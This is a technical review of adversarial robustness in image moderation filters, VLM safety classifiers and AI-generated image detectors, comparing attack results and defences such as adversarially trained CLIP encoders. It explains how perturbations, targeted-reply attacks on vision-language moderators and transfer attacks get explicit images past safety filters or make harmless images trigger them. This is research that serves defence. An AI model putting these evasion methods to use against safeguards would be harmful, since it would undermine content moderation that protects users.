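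| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 41.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 |
| SD_Filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 56.3 |

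The published average gives random noise and the single-step attack a quarter of the weight each. A classifier that fails on every image under PGD could still average 75%. An attacker who can compute gradients will use whichever method works, so the lowest figure in each row is the most informative, though it is still only an upper bound on robustness. For the five conventional classifiers, that figure is at most 0.2%. The PGD results on AI-generated images are similarly low, with NudeNet the highest at 0.3%.

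This largely undermines UnsafeBench's conclusion that building a classifier on a large pretrained model such as CLIP makes it more robust than training a small one from scratch. The paper's evidence is that NudeNet has a lower average than the four CLIP-based classifiers. Most of that difference comes from the single-step attack. The difference disappears under PGD, and the safety checker does worse than NudeNet under DeepFool.

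A single step fooled NudeNet on about 90% of images and the CLIP-based classifiers on 29% to 50%. Perhaps the gradient of a CLIP encoder changes more along the way, so that one long step is less effective than a hundred short ones. That would slow down only an attacker who doesn't use the standard multi-step method. CLIP may not be the cause of the difference, since NudeNet is the only conventional classifier without it and also differs in its network design, training images and labels. All five classifiers are already at the bottom of the scale with a budget of 0.01, but a test with much smaller budgets might still show that the CLIP-based ones need a larger change before they fail.

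UnsafeBench also concludes that most classifiers are easier to attack on AI-generated images, but this too depends on the attack. Under the single-step attack, MultiHeaded still classified 71% of web images correctly, compared with 47% of AI-generated ones. The classifiers were also less confident about AI-generated images, which suggests that these images are closer to the decision boundary. Under PGD, the difference disappears for the conventional classifiers because they misclassify nearly all images of both kinds.

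The benchmark also doesn't distinguish unsafe images that pass from safe images that the classifier blocks. This matters for the VLMs, because a model with 71% robust accuracy overall could score much lower on unsafe images alone. It hardly matters for the conventional classifiers, since PGD could force almost any verdict in either direction.

### Attacking an answer instead of a score

LLaVA also uses a CLIP image encoder, so its 71.2% under PGD needs an explanation. Either the language model behind the encoder makes the classification more stable, or the attack works less well on a system that outputs text.

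A conventional classifier gives the attacker one number to push past a threshold. A VLM writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If an attack only drives the model away from its present reply, the result may be a sentence that has nothing to do with safety. Qu and colleagues therefore chose a target reply with the opposite verdict and made it more probable. For a target reply with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and a question $q$, this means looking for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

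$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p\big(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\,q,\,x+\delta\big)$$

within the budget. They stopped once RoBERTa read the model's reply as the opposite verdict.

Such an attack can fail even if the model is easy to fool, because the formula scores the exact wording of the target. Suppose the target is "the image is safe", and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.5 and "safe" a probability of 0.1. Raising "the" to 1 lowers the sum by 0.69 but does not affect the verdict. Raising "safe" to 0.2 lowers the sum by the same amount, so the attack can use up much of its small budget on phrasing.

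Two results suggest that the PGD attack on the VLMs was weak. Increasing the number of PGD steps from one to as many as 100 cut Q16's robust accuracy by 50 percentage points but LLaVA's by only 7. With the same budget, DeepFool fooled LLaVA on 54% of the images, while PGD fooled it on 29%. PGD therefore missed successful perturbations for many images, so LLaVA's robust accuracy is at most 46% and InstructBLIP's at most 16%. Both figures are still higher than those of the conventional classifiers, but the test doesn't show how much a stronger attack would reduce this advantage.

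Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that an attack's success depends heavily on the question put to the model and the reply the attack aims for. They altered 1,000 unsafe images to make VLMs rate them as safer, and varied the question and target reply in one experiment. With a scoring method that breaks a safety policy into separate conditions, the unaltered images averaged 72 out of 100 for safety. Asking whether the image was safe and aiming for "yes" lowered the score to 32, so a test of this version alone would have wrongly suggested that the model resists attack. Aiming for a whole sentence that called the image safe, in the style of UnsafeBench, gave 65. Their own version, which does not ask about safety, gave 90. With another scoring method, the UnsafeBench style did better than theirs, 73 to 65. They suggest that long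 targets spread the gradient over too many tokens, and that questions mentioning safety can trigger the caution that models learn in training.

### The fine-tuned model and attacks adapted to it

Qu and colleagues also trained LLaVA further on 80% of their images and named the result PerspectiveVision. On the other 20% it had an F1 of 0.844, slightly less than the 0.859 of simple heads that they trained on CLIP embeddings. It generalised better, with a mean F1 of 0.81 on five outside datasets against 0.70 for the heads. (These are plain means of the five scores; the paper gives averages of 0.84 and 0.75.)

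Under PGD attack, PerspectiveVision still correctly classified 92.6% of the UnsafeBench test images it had classified correctly before. On an outside set of AI-generated images, the figure was 88.6%, so familiarity with the benchmark's images explains only a small part of the result. The improvement over plain LLaVA is surprising because the extra training included no perturbed images. That training may have raised the model's confidence scores, making its classifications harder to change with an attack of the same budget.

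Showing that a defence works requires testing it against an attacker who knows about it and adapts to it. Qu and colleagues adapted their attack to VLMs in general by aiming for a particular reply, but they used the same setup for PerspectiveVision and describe no attack designed for the retrained model, which replies in a new format. The 92.6% shows that an attack with visible weaknesses became less effective after the model changed.

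*Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (Muneer and Woo, 2025) leaves a similar gap. Its filter combines the CLIP features of an image with those of its prompt, and the training data included 20,000 adversarial examples. The MMA-Diffusion attack succeeded 80% of the time against Stable Diffusion's safety checker, 85% against Q16 and 4% against the new filter. But the adversarial training examples also came from MMA-Diffusion, so the filter had been trained on attacks of this kind.

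In an outside test of PerspectiveVision, Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on plain LLaVA, without using PerspectiveVision's weights, and applied them to 750 unsafe images. The share that PerspectiveVision judged safe rose from 26.5% to 60.7%, while random noise raised it only to 29.5%. The increase equals nearly half of the images the model had flagged before the attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255, about three times that of UnsafeBench, so the two results can both be right, although this attacker also knew less about the target.

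### Newer VLM moderators

By 2026, developers could choose among many VLMs trained for moderation. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is one, and a comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) also includes Meta's Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-CS. But two of the three best moderators in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of models that take several kinds of media, were general-purpose models. One of them, MiMo-V2.5, had the highest overall score, 91.9, while the best specialised moderator scored 86.0.

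These models still make mistakes on unperturbed images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images in its dataset. Measured accuracy can also vary a lot with the test setup. ShieldGemma 2's developers report an F1 of 0.64 on UnsafeBench's sexual images, while *KidsNanny* (2026) reports 0.77 and says that the threshold, the prompt and the selection of images may explain the difference. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.785 for the 2022 safety checker on this category, which is close to the higher figure and well above the lower one, though the sets of images may differ.

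Meta's *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, November 2024) tested the model of the same name on 100 harmful conversations that included images, giving the attacker full access to it. Without an attack, the model passed 21% of the harmful prompts as safe. Under a PGD attack, it passed 70% with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 82% with no effective limit. It did much better when it was also given the chatbot's reply, passing 6% without an attack and 22% with one. The model then relied mainly on the words of the reply, which changes to the image don't affect. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both prompts and replies, but a platform that only hosts pictures has no replies to check.

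In a footnote, they mention that an attacker could also make the model flag harmless conversations, but they saw no useful purpose in it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a purpose in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. Someone could spread slightly altered everyday pictures online, so that a service blocks ordinary users who upload them and perhaps, after enough complaints, switches off its filter. They tested this on four released moderators, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, with full access to the weights but without knowing what users would ask about the pictures. With a budget of 8/255, the moderators flagged 70% to 81% of the altered harmless images. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78% to 71%, and the most effective smoothing method lowered it to 61%.

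Perturbations that Shi and colleagues computed on one moderator fooled another less than 4% of the time, which they attributed to the moderators' different image encoders. But Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, found that keeping a moderator's model secret is not enough to protect it. They computed perturbations on several public CLIP models at once and tested them on commercial systems whose internals they did not know. They altered ten explicit images in ten ways each, within a budget of 8/255. Two commercial NSFW detectors flagged all ten originals, with average confidence above 98%, but classified the altered versions as neutral. Three commercial image generators refused to edit any of the originals but accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and on the kind of harmless image that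 the perturbation imitated.

Ten hand-picked images are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed in general. Attacks also don't always carry over to commercial models. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations on a single open VLM to make GPT-5 rate image quality higher, but its scores rose by less than one point out of 100. Zhang and colleagues may have had more success because they used several encoders at once, though the tasks also differed. Their result still shows that replacing a CLIP-based filter with a commercial VLM does not by itself stop perturbations computed on CLIP.

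## The LAION NSFW detector and adversarially trained encoders

An operator can try to make CLIP's image encoder harder to fool instead of looking for a filter that doesn't use it. Croce and colleagues retrained CLIP encoders on perturbed images, then compared how well they, ordinary CLIP and the detector that LAION used to clean its largest dataset recognised explicit images under attack. The retrained encoder resisted most attempts to hide explicit images, but did much worse against attempts to make harmless images look explicit.

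### The detector and the cleaning of LAION-5B

The LAION NSFW detector is a four-layer head on top of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that Stable Diffusion's safety checker also uses. LAION trained the head on 240,000 samples to separate safe from unsafe images. For each image it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which LAION calls p_unsafe. UnsafeBench lists the detector as NSFW_Detector.

According to *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, its image-text pairs came with NSFW scores so that users could filter them. LAION had also filtered the data before release. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset still contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew it at once. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes the clean-up. Child protection organisations supplied hashes (digital fingerprints)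 of known files and links, and LAION matched these against its own records to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. That number includes the 1,008 from Stanford, and LAION believes many of the others no longer worked.

LAION published the cleaned dataset in August 2024 in two versions, which it had also filtered with the detector. The "research" version leaves out about 65 million items that scored above 0.95 and whose text also matched a list of suspicious keywords. The "research-safe" version leaves out everything that scored above 0.45, about 176 million items or 3% of the dataset. LAION chose the 0.45 cut-off by looking at samples and judging where most explicit images disappeared.

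LAION concluded that current filters alone cannot reliably keep abuse material out of data collected from the web, and it recommends that people who build such datasets use hash lists. A hash list covers only what an organisation has already found, so dataset builders still need a detector for everything else. Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, and LAION has hashes of the original images from early 2023, so a newly altered picture cannot enter it unnoticed. Croce and colleagues worry that future versions might admit explicit images that someone has perturbed to look safe.

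### How the detector fared under attack

The test images came from a public collection with neutral, suggestive and pornographic groups. LAION's detector only distinguishes safe from unsafe, so Croce and colleagues left out the suggestive group when they tested it. Their attacker knew the encoder but not the head. The attack altered an image, within a budget of 8/255, to bring its embedding closer to those of a few example pictures from the opposite group. For two embeddings of length 1,

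$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v),$$

so reducing the distance is the same as raising the cosine similarity.

The table gives the percentage of images that each detector classified correctly. The second and third detectors assign each image the label of the most similar stored image. "Retrained" refers to an encoder trained with FARE, which is explained below.

| Detector | Safe, clean | Unsafe, clean | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
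|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
| Nearest image, ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Nearest image, retrained CLIP | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| LAION detector or retrained CLIP flags the image | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

LAION's detector recognised 99.6% of the explicit images before the attack and 28.2% after it. When the attacker also knew the detector's classification head, accuracy fell to zero on both groups of images.

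LAION has published the head of its NSFW detector, which allowed Qu and colleagues to defeat the detector almost completely in UnsafeBench. The relevant figure for the public detector is therefore zero. The 28.2% is closer to what a company could expect if it trained a private head on the same public encoder.

Ordinary CLIP did even worse as a nearest-image detector. In a version of the test that kept the suggestive group, its accuracy on explicit images fell from 91.6% to 4.2%, and it labelled 89.0% of them neutral. This detector has no head that could respond unexpectedly, but the two detectors also use different encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the head.

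### Two ways to retrain an encoder

Adversarial training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so researchers first tried adapting a CLIP model that was already trained. The two best-known methods, TeCoA (2023) and FARE (2024), continue training the image encoder on perturbed images and leave the text encoder unchanged. Both usually use ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 everyday classes. They differ in their training objectives.

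TeCoA is supervised, meaning that it uses the class labels. Write $t_k$ for the name of class $k$ in a short phrase and $f_k(x)=\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))$ for the similarity between the image and that phrase. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x+\delta)}} .$$

Training lowers this loss by making the correct class name win even under the worst perturbation that the attack finds.

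FARE needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$, and trains the new encoder $\phi$ to give a perturbed image the embedding that the old encoder gave the clean one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Let $r$ be the square root of this loss for some image. The allowed perturbations include zero, so the new embedding of the clean image is also within $r$ of the old one. By the triangle inequality, no perturbation within the budget can move the new embedding by more than $2r$. With the new encoder, a linear head with weights $w$ gives the perturbed image a score within $\|w\|r$ of the score it gave the clean image with the old encoder. If an explicit image used to score 0.5 above the cut-off and $\|w\|r$ is 0.2, the filter will block every perturbed version within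 the budget.

Training only estimates the maximum, and $r$ may be larger for pictures unlike those in ImageNet. But the formula shows why FARE appeals to operators. If it works well, they can swap the encoder and keep their heads, thresholds and stored vectors. LAION's detector would be an obvious candidate, since a FARE version of ViT-L/14 exists. Croce and colleagues tested a separate nearest-image detector that used a retrained ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional version of CLIP, but they did not test LAION's head on the FARE ViT-L/14.

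TeCoA gives no such assurance, because its loss doesn't constrain where an embedding lies as long as the right class name is the best match. ImageNet has no class for explicit images, so the loss doesn't directly stop the encoder from moving their embeddings closer to those of harmless images. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the TeCoA version recognised only 32.2% of explicit images without any attack, compared with 92.6% for ordinary CLIP and 94.8% for the FARE version. The TeCoA version of ConvNeXt-B did better, at 79.0%.

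TeCoA is more robust than FARE on ImageNet classification, the task it trains for. Its ConvNeXt-B version classified 35.3% of images correctly under attack at 4/255, against 23.4% for FARE and zero for ordinary CLIP. On 13 other datasets, TeCoA was still slightly more robust (31.8% against 28.4%) but less accurate on clean images (56.2% against 60.2%). Ordinary CLIP scored 71.6% on those clean images, so both methods lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

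### The retrained encoder on explicit images

With all three groups of images, the FARE encoder recognised 92.2% of explicit images before the attack and 75.0% after it. Without the suggestive group, the figures were 98.4% and 82.8%. Most of the difference between the two tests under attack arises because the three-group test counts a "suggestive" label on an explicit image as an error. In that test, the encoder labelled 18.6% of attacked explicit images neutral and another 6.4% suggestive. In the two-group test, it labelled 17.2% safe. A platform that also reviews suggestive images would therefore miss about the same share of attacked explicit images with either set of labels.

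This is a large improvement over ordinary CLIP and over earlier image-similarity measures designed to withstand attacks. The best of those, R-LPIPS, recognised 35.2% of attacked explicit images. Croce and colleagues needed only 500 stored pictures per group to get their own result, less than 1% of the number LAION used to train the head of its NSFW detector.

The retrained encoder protects harmless images less well. Under attack, it recognised 50.6% of them in the three-group test and 56.4% in the two-group test, so someone trying to make a filter block ordinary pictures would succeed with nearly half of them. On clean harmless images, its error rate was 7.8%, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector.

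Croce and colleagues found similar protection when they used the encoder to detect pictures of guns. Under attack, ordinary CLIP fell from 99.1% to 9.9%, while the retrained encoder fell only from 98.0% to 92.4%. But these pictures came from the ImageNet training set, on which the encoder had been adversarially trained, so the result for explicit images is a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar content.

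### Closer agreement with human judgements

Adversarial training made the CLIP encoders less accurate on clean ImageNet images, as it usually does, but it brought their similarity judgements closer to those of people. In NIGHTS, a dataset of generated images, people chose which of two images looked more like a reference image. Ordinary CLIP with ConvNeXt-B agreed with the human choice 87.2% of the time, the FARE version 90.6% and the TeCoA version 92.3%. The gain appeared with every CLIP encoder in the study, and also on BAPPS, a dataset of small image patches with various distortions.

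Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that tiny pixel changes can alter. The remaining features would depend more on shape and content, which people also rely on. Their experiments in reconstructing pictures from embeddings alone fit this explanation. Reconstructions from ordinary CLIP embeddings looked like noise, while those from the retrained encoders showed recognisable subjects and some readable text.

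An encoder can agree more often with people on NIGHTS and still become worse at detecting explicit images. When Croce and colleagues trained the encoders further on the human choices, ordinary CLIP's agreement rose to 95.4%, but its accuracy on clean explicit images fell from 91.6% to 76.2%, and the FARE encoder's fell from 92.2% to 85.0%. After this training, the adversarially trained encoders no longer had an advantage over ordinary CLIP on NIGHTS. On a third dataset, THINGS, where the task is to pick the odd one out of three images, the FARE encoder gained only half a point and the TeCoA encoder lost more than two.

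### Combining the two detectors

As a simple fix for LAION's detector, Croce and colleagues proposed running it alongside the retrained encoder and blocking an image if either flags it. This combination recognised 99.8% of clean explicit images and 91.0% of attacked ones. They call the second figure a lower bound, but whether it is one depends on how they computed it.

They attacked the two detectors separately, producing two altered copies of each picture, and counted a picture as caught if either detector flagged its own copy. A real uploader has to fool both detectors with a single copy, which is harder, so the count would be a lower bound if each attack found a successful perturbation whenever one existed. But the attack on LAION's detector missed some. It left 28.2% of explicit images flagged, although an attacker who knows the head can reduce that to zero. Without those catches, the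 count falls to 82.8%, which is the retrained encoder's own result against an attacker who did not know the stored images. The true figure could therefore be above or below 91.0%, and measuring it would take an attack on both detectors at once.

To get a harmless image blocked, an attacker needs to trigger only one of the two detectors and can choose the easier one. The combination cleared 9.3% of attacked harmless images, which is an upper bound because existing attacks already push the share that low. If the attacker knows LAION's head, the share falls to zero. Requiring both detectors to agree before blocking an image would shift the weakness to explicit images, since an attacker would then need to fool only LAION's detector.

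The combination also makes more mistakes without any attack. It wrongly flagged 10.4% of clean harmless images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. Croce and colleagues think this loss is probably acceptable for a training dataset, where a discarded image is easy to do without. It would be much harder to justify on a platform that blocks its users' photographs, and Shi and colleagues have described why someone might cause such false alarms on purpose.

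### Limits of the attack tests

Croce and colleagues trained their encoders against perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested them on explicit images at 8/255, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the training budget. But on NIGHTS, the robust accuracy of the retrained encoder they checked fell to zero as they increased the budget. Researchers choose small budgets so that people won't notice the change, but someone uploading an explicit picture may not mind some visible grain.

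The attack on the nearest-image detectors was also not the strongest possible, because it aimed at example pictures from the opposite group and did not use the stored images that determine the classification. The TeCoA version of ViT-B/16 recognised 36.8% of explicit images after the attack, up from 32.2% before it. A worst-case attack could not have raised accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. Croce and colleagues checked their attacks on NIGHTS, where neither ten times as many steps nor a black-box attack made a difference at 4/255, but they report no such check for explicit images.

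The explicit-image test also limited only the largest change to any pixel value. On NIGHTS and BAPPS, Croce and colleagues tested a limit on the overall length of the perturbation as well. The FARE encoder had not been trained against such changes. On NIGHTS, it kept 66.1% accuracy under this limit, compared with 74.3% under the pixel limit. On BAPPS, it kept 6.0%, compared with 19.0%.

Besides adding small perturbations, an attacker can get an image past a filter by diluting its content with unrelated detail or by changing its style or layout. Adversarial training does not address these methods, and it may make unusual pictures harder to recognise. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of vision-language models under natural variation, found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

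In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested encoders on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. They measured 70.8% accuracy for ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14 and 23.7% for FARE, its adversarially trained version. The difference was less than five points on standard ImageNet pictures, so an operator who tested a new encoder only on typical images could miss most of the loss in accuracy.

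### Stronger encoders and their cost

Much of the work in 2026 has tried to improve the balance between robustness and clean accuracy without training a new encoder from scratch. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, replaced ImageNet with a million image-caption pairs from the web and used CLIP's original training task on perturbed images. They compared the result with earlier methods on 14 datasets, at a budget of only 1/255:

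| Encoder (ViT-B/32) | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 62.0 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.0 |
| Xing and colleagues' method | 55.8 | 38.4 |

The new method beats TeCoA on both clean and robust accuracy, but FARE has the highest clean accuracy of the retrained encoders. Against perturbations of 4/255, the new method's robust accuracy was only 5.9%. These encoders were trained against perturbations of 1/255, and training against larger ones would probably improve robustness but further reduce clean accuracy.

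Other studies report a similar balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) exceeds FARE's robust accuracy by up to 17 percentage points at 1/255, but not its clean accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports clean accuracy 2.5% higher than FARE's on average, though still below ordinary CLIP's. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder as TeCoA does and another as FARE does, and aligns their embeddings with those of a third encoder.

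Training CLIP on perturbed images from the start has produced larger gains. Wang, Xie and colleagues trained an encoder this way on about a billion web images. It classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, close to the 76.6% of OpenAI's best CLIP model, and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. FARE reached 35.4% under the same attack, but Wang and Xie's encoder is larger and learned from different data, so the training method does not account for the whole difference. Adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. Few filter operators could afford that, but they can use an encoder that somebody else has trained and released.

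Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested adversarially trained encoders in LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those written by people. On clean images, LLaVA scored 100.3 with ordinary CLIP, 87.6 with a FARE encoder and 96.1 with an encoder trained on perturbed web images from the start. Under their strongest attack, at 8/255, the scores fell to 1.1, 13.0 and 41.6 respectively. The encoder trained on perturbed images from the start lost more than half of its score under this attack, but it outperformed FARE both with and without the attack.

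Malik and colleagues attribute the lower limit on FARE's robustness to its requirement that the new embeddings match the old ones. If they are right, the same requirement that lets an operator keep existing heads and thresholds also limits the protection. Their comparison does not establish this, because the stronger encoders were also trained on far more data. An encoder trained on ImageNet alone, without the matching requirement, did worse than FARE, so dropping the requirement is not enough on its own to improve on FARE. Either way, an operator who adopts one of the stronger encoders has to retrain the head and reset the thresholds.

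In the same study, Malik and colleagues tested whether training the rest of a system could compensate for a weak encoder. They kept ordinary CLIP and trained the rest of LLaVA on perturbed images. The model's captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues had also tried this, and their model stopped working entirely. Both groups found that training the rest of the model on perturbed images helped when they started from a robust encoder. This suggests that retraining a moderation filter's head on attacked images is a poor substitute for a better encoder, although a small head is a much simpler system than LLaVA.

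These studies measured classification, captioning and question answering, not the detection of explicit images. The choice of training images may matter more for a specialised task. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) applied FARE to systems that predict how an environment will change, and found that it needed training images from the task itself instead of ImageNet. FARE requires no labels, so a platform could train it on its own uploads. Explicit images are harder to collect, which is why Croce and colleagues kept their set of stored images small.

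### Detecting the perturbation instead

An operator can also leave the encoder unchanged and try to detect altered images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary CLIP for this because it is so sensitive to small perturbations. The detector compares an image with ten phrases about noise, tampering and similar defects. It combines the ten similarities into one score, using weights based on how the similarities vary across 200 clean images. It doesn't need access to the classifier it protects.

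They tested it on perturbations computed against four image classifiers. For PGD at 8/255, the AUROC was between 95% and nearly 100%, depending on the classifier. DeepFool and CW, two attacks that look for the smallest sufficient change, were harder to detect, with an AUROC of 63% to 86% for each. Krakover and colleagues found that these perturbations tend to follow the edges in a picture and so look less like noise. This is a serious gap for moderation because DeepFool was highly effective against Stable Diffusion's safety checker in UnsafeBench.

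Krakover and colleagues describe the detector as independent of the attack, but they chose the phrases partly by how well each separated clean from attacked images. The results also depend heavily on wording, since "A noisy image" was useless although phrases with nearly the same meaning worked. The detector relies on the 200 clean images resembling those it will check, so heavily compressed or grainy uploads might trigger it.

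Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million uploads are perturbed, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the unperturbed ones will flag 95 attacked images and about 10,000 ordinary ones. An operator could send the flagged images to a slower check but could not reasonably block them all.

In the main experiments, the attacks targeted only the classifiers, so Krakover and colleagues do not show how the detector performs against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could use CLIP's public weights and the ten phrases, all listed in the paper, to look for a perturbation that fools the filter and keeps the detector's score in the normal range. These two aims might conflict, which would make the attack harder, but nobody can tell how much harder without trying it.

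Malik and colleagues tested a related defence against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. They added random noise to each image before ordinary CLIP processed it, which raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models. The noise disrupted the perturbation and moved the features of attacked images back towards those of the clean originals. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* had reported that a little noise moves attacked embeddings less than natural ones, whereas Malik and colleagues found that attacked features moved more. The strength of the noise may explain the difference, but anyone building a detector based on how far noise moves an embedding would need to know which pattern to expect.

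The noise still helped when the attacker knew the defender would add it and prepared for many random versions of it. According to Malik and colleagues, it does not help against an attacker who has full access and adapts to the whole defence.

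## Detecting AI-generated images with CLIP features

Unlike a moderation filter, which classifies images by what they show, a forensic detector detects whether an image came from a camera or an image generator. Researchers turned to CLIP because detectors built specifically for this task kept failing on new generators. CLIP-based detectors worked much better on unfamiliar generators, although CLIP's training seems poorly suited to the task. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a photograph and a good fake of the same scene deserve the same caption. However, an attacker who knows such a detector can fool it on practically every image.

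### Detectors that learned one generator's traces

*Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) examined a convolutional network (CNN) that earlier researchers had trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. The CNN correctly identified about 60% of the images from two other GANs as AI-generated, but only 3% to 5% of those from two diffusion models and an open version of DALL·E. It labelled more than 98% of photographs correctly.

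GANs leave a regular pattern in the fine detail of their images, and the CNN had apparently learned to detect that pattern and little else. It labelled everything without the pattern as real, so Ojha and colleagues call its "real" category a sink. Adjusting the threshold helped only partly. Even with the best threshold for each test set, chosen using the test labels, the CNN's average accuracy was 76%.

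To fix this, they froze CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, which had never been trained to separate real images from fakes, and trained a single linear layer on its 768 output numbers, using the same ProGAN data. Later papers call this detector UnivFD. Its accuracy averaged about 95% on GAN images, compared with 85% for the best earlier detector. On images from the diffusion models and DALL·E, it averaged about 82%, compared with 53% to 58% for versions of the CNN.

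UnivFD's accuracy depended on keeping the CLIP encoder frozen. When Ojha and colleagues trained the whole encoder on the same images, average accuracy over all 19 test sets fell from 81% to 61%, below the CNN's 65%. The pretraining data also mattered, since encoders trained to classify ImageNet photographs did worse than CLIP. UnivFD was less accurate on face swaps and on images from several specialised image-processing networks, scoring between 58% and 72%.

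### Learning from a few examples

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) needed far less training data in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*. They had one diffusion model generate an image from each photograph's caption, then trained a linear classifier on the CLIP features of these pairs of real and generated images. Because both images in a pair show roughly the same thing, the classifier can't succeed by learning which subjects are common among fakes.

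With 10,000 pairs, the detector's AUROC averaged 89.8% over 18 generators, compared with 84.1% for UnivFD and 84.2% for the best other detector. With ten pairs, it still scored above 85% on both GANs and diffusion models, but not on commercial tools. The detectors also differed most on commercial tools. UnivFD scored only 36% on DALL·E 3, so it tended to rank those images as more authentic than photographs. The new detector scored 78%, or 93% when its training images included resized and compressed copies.

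These AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing a new generator's images. In the commercial-tool tests, the version trained without altered copies ranked most pairs of real and generated images correctly, with an AUROC of 80.5%, but it classified only 53% of images correctly because the fixed threshold of 0.5 was wrong for those images.

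Cozzolino and colleagues also tested whether their detector relied on low-level traces, the faint statistical patterns a generator leaves in fine detail. In the first test, they shrank generated images to remove the traces. In the second, they added traces to photographs by passing them through the part of Stable Diffusion XL that compresses and rebuilds an image. A CNN detector had separated photographs from Stable Diffusion images perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 42–46% in the first test and 68–80% in the second. The CLIP detector with altered copies in its training data started at 90–94% and scored 92–96% in the first test and 84–94% in the second.

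They concluded that CLIP features provide "some immunity to malicious attacks targeting low-level artifacts". The evidence supports that limited claim, but neither test used the detector's gradients, so the results don't cover perturbations computed against the detector itself.

### Eight detectors under attack

Several of the same researchers tested this a year later. De Rosa and colleagues compared four CNN detectors with four based on CLIP-type encoders. Two of the CLIP detectors had one trained layer on a frozen encoder, like UnivFD, and in the other two, training also changed the encoder. All eight were trained on the same collection of photographs and diffusion-generated images. The test set contained 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from latent diffusion models, a type that includes Stable Diffusion.

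The researchers used four attacks, the first of which was PGD. The second varied the image's size and position while computing the perturbation, to make it less dependent on one particular model. The third searched for a perturbation that survives compression, resizing and blurring. The fourth computed one universal pattern intended to mislead the detector on most images. The researchers ran each attack at two strengths, with an average distortion corresponding to a typical change of at most about four brightness steps out of 255 at the lower strength and eight at the higher.

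When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the three image-specific attacks succeeded 100% of the time against all eight detectors at both strengths, and the universal pattern succeeded more than 70% of the time. CLIP features gave no protection in this setting. As in UnsafeBench, the detectors failed completely against the image-specific attacks, so the results don't show whether the families would differ at smaller budgets.

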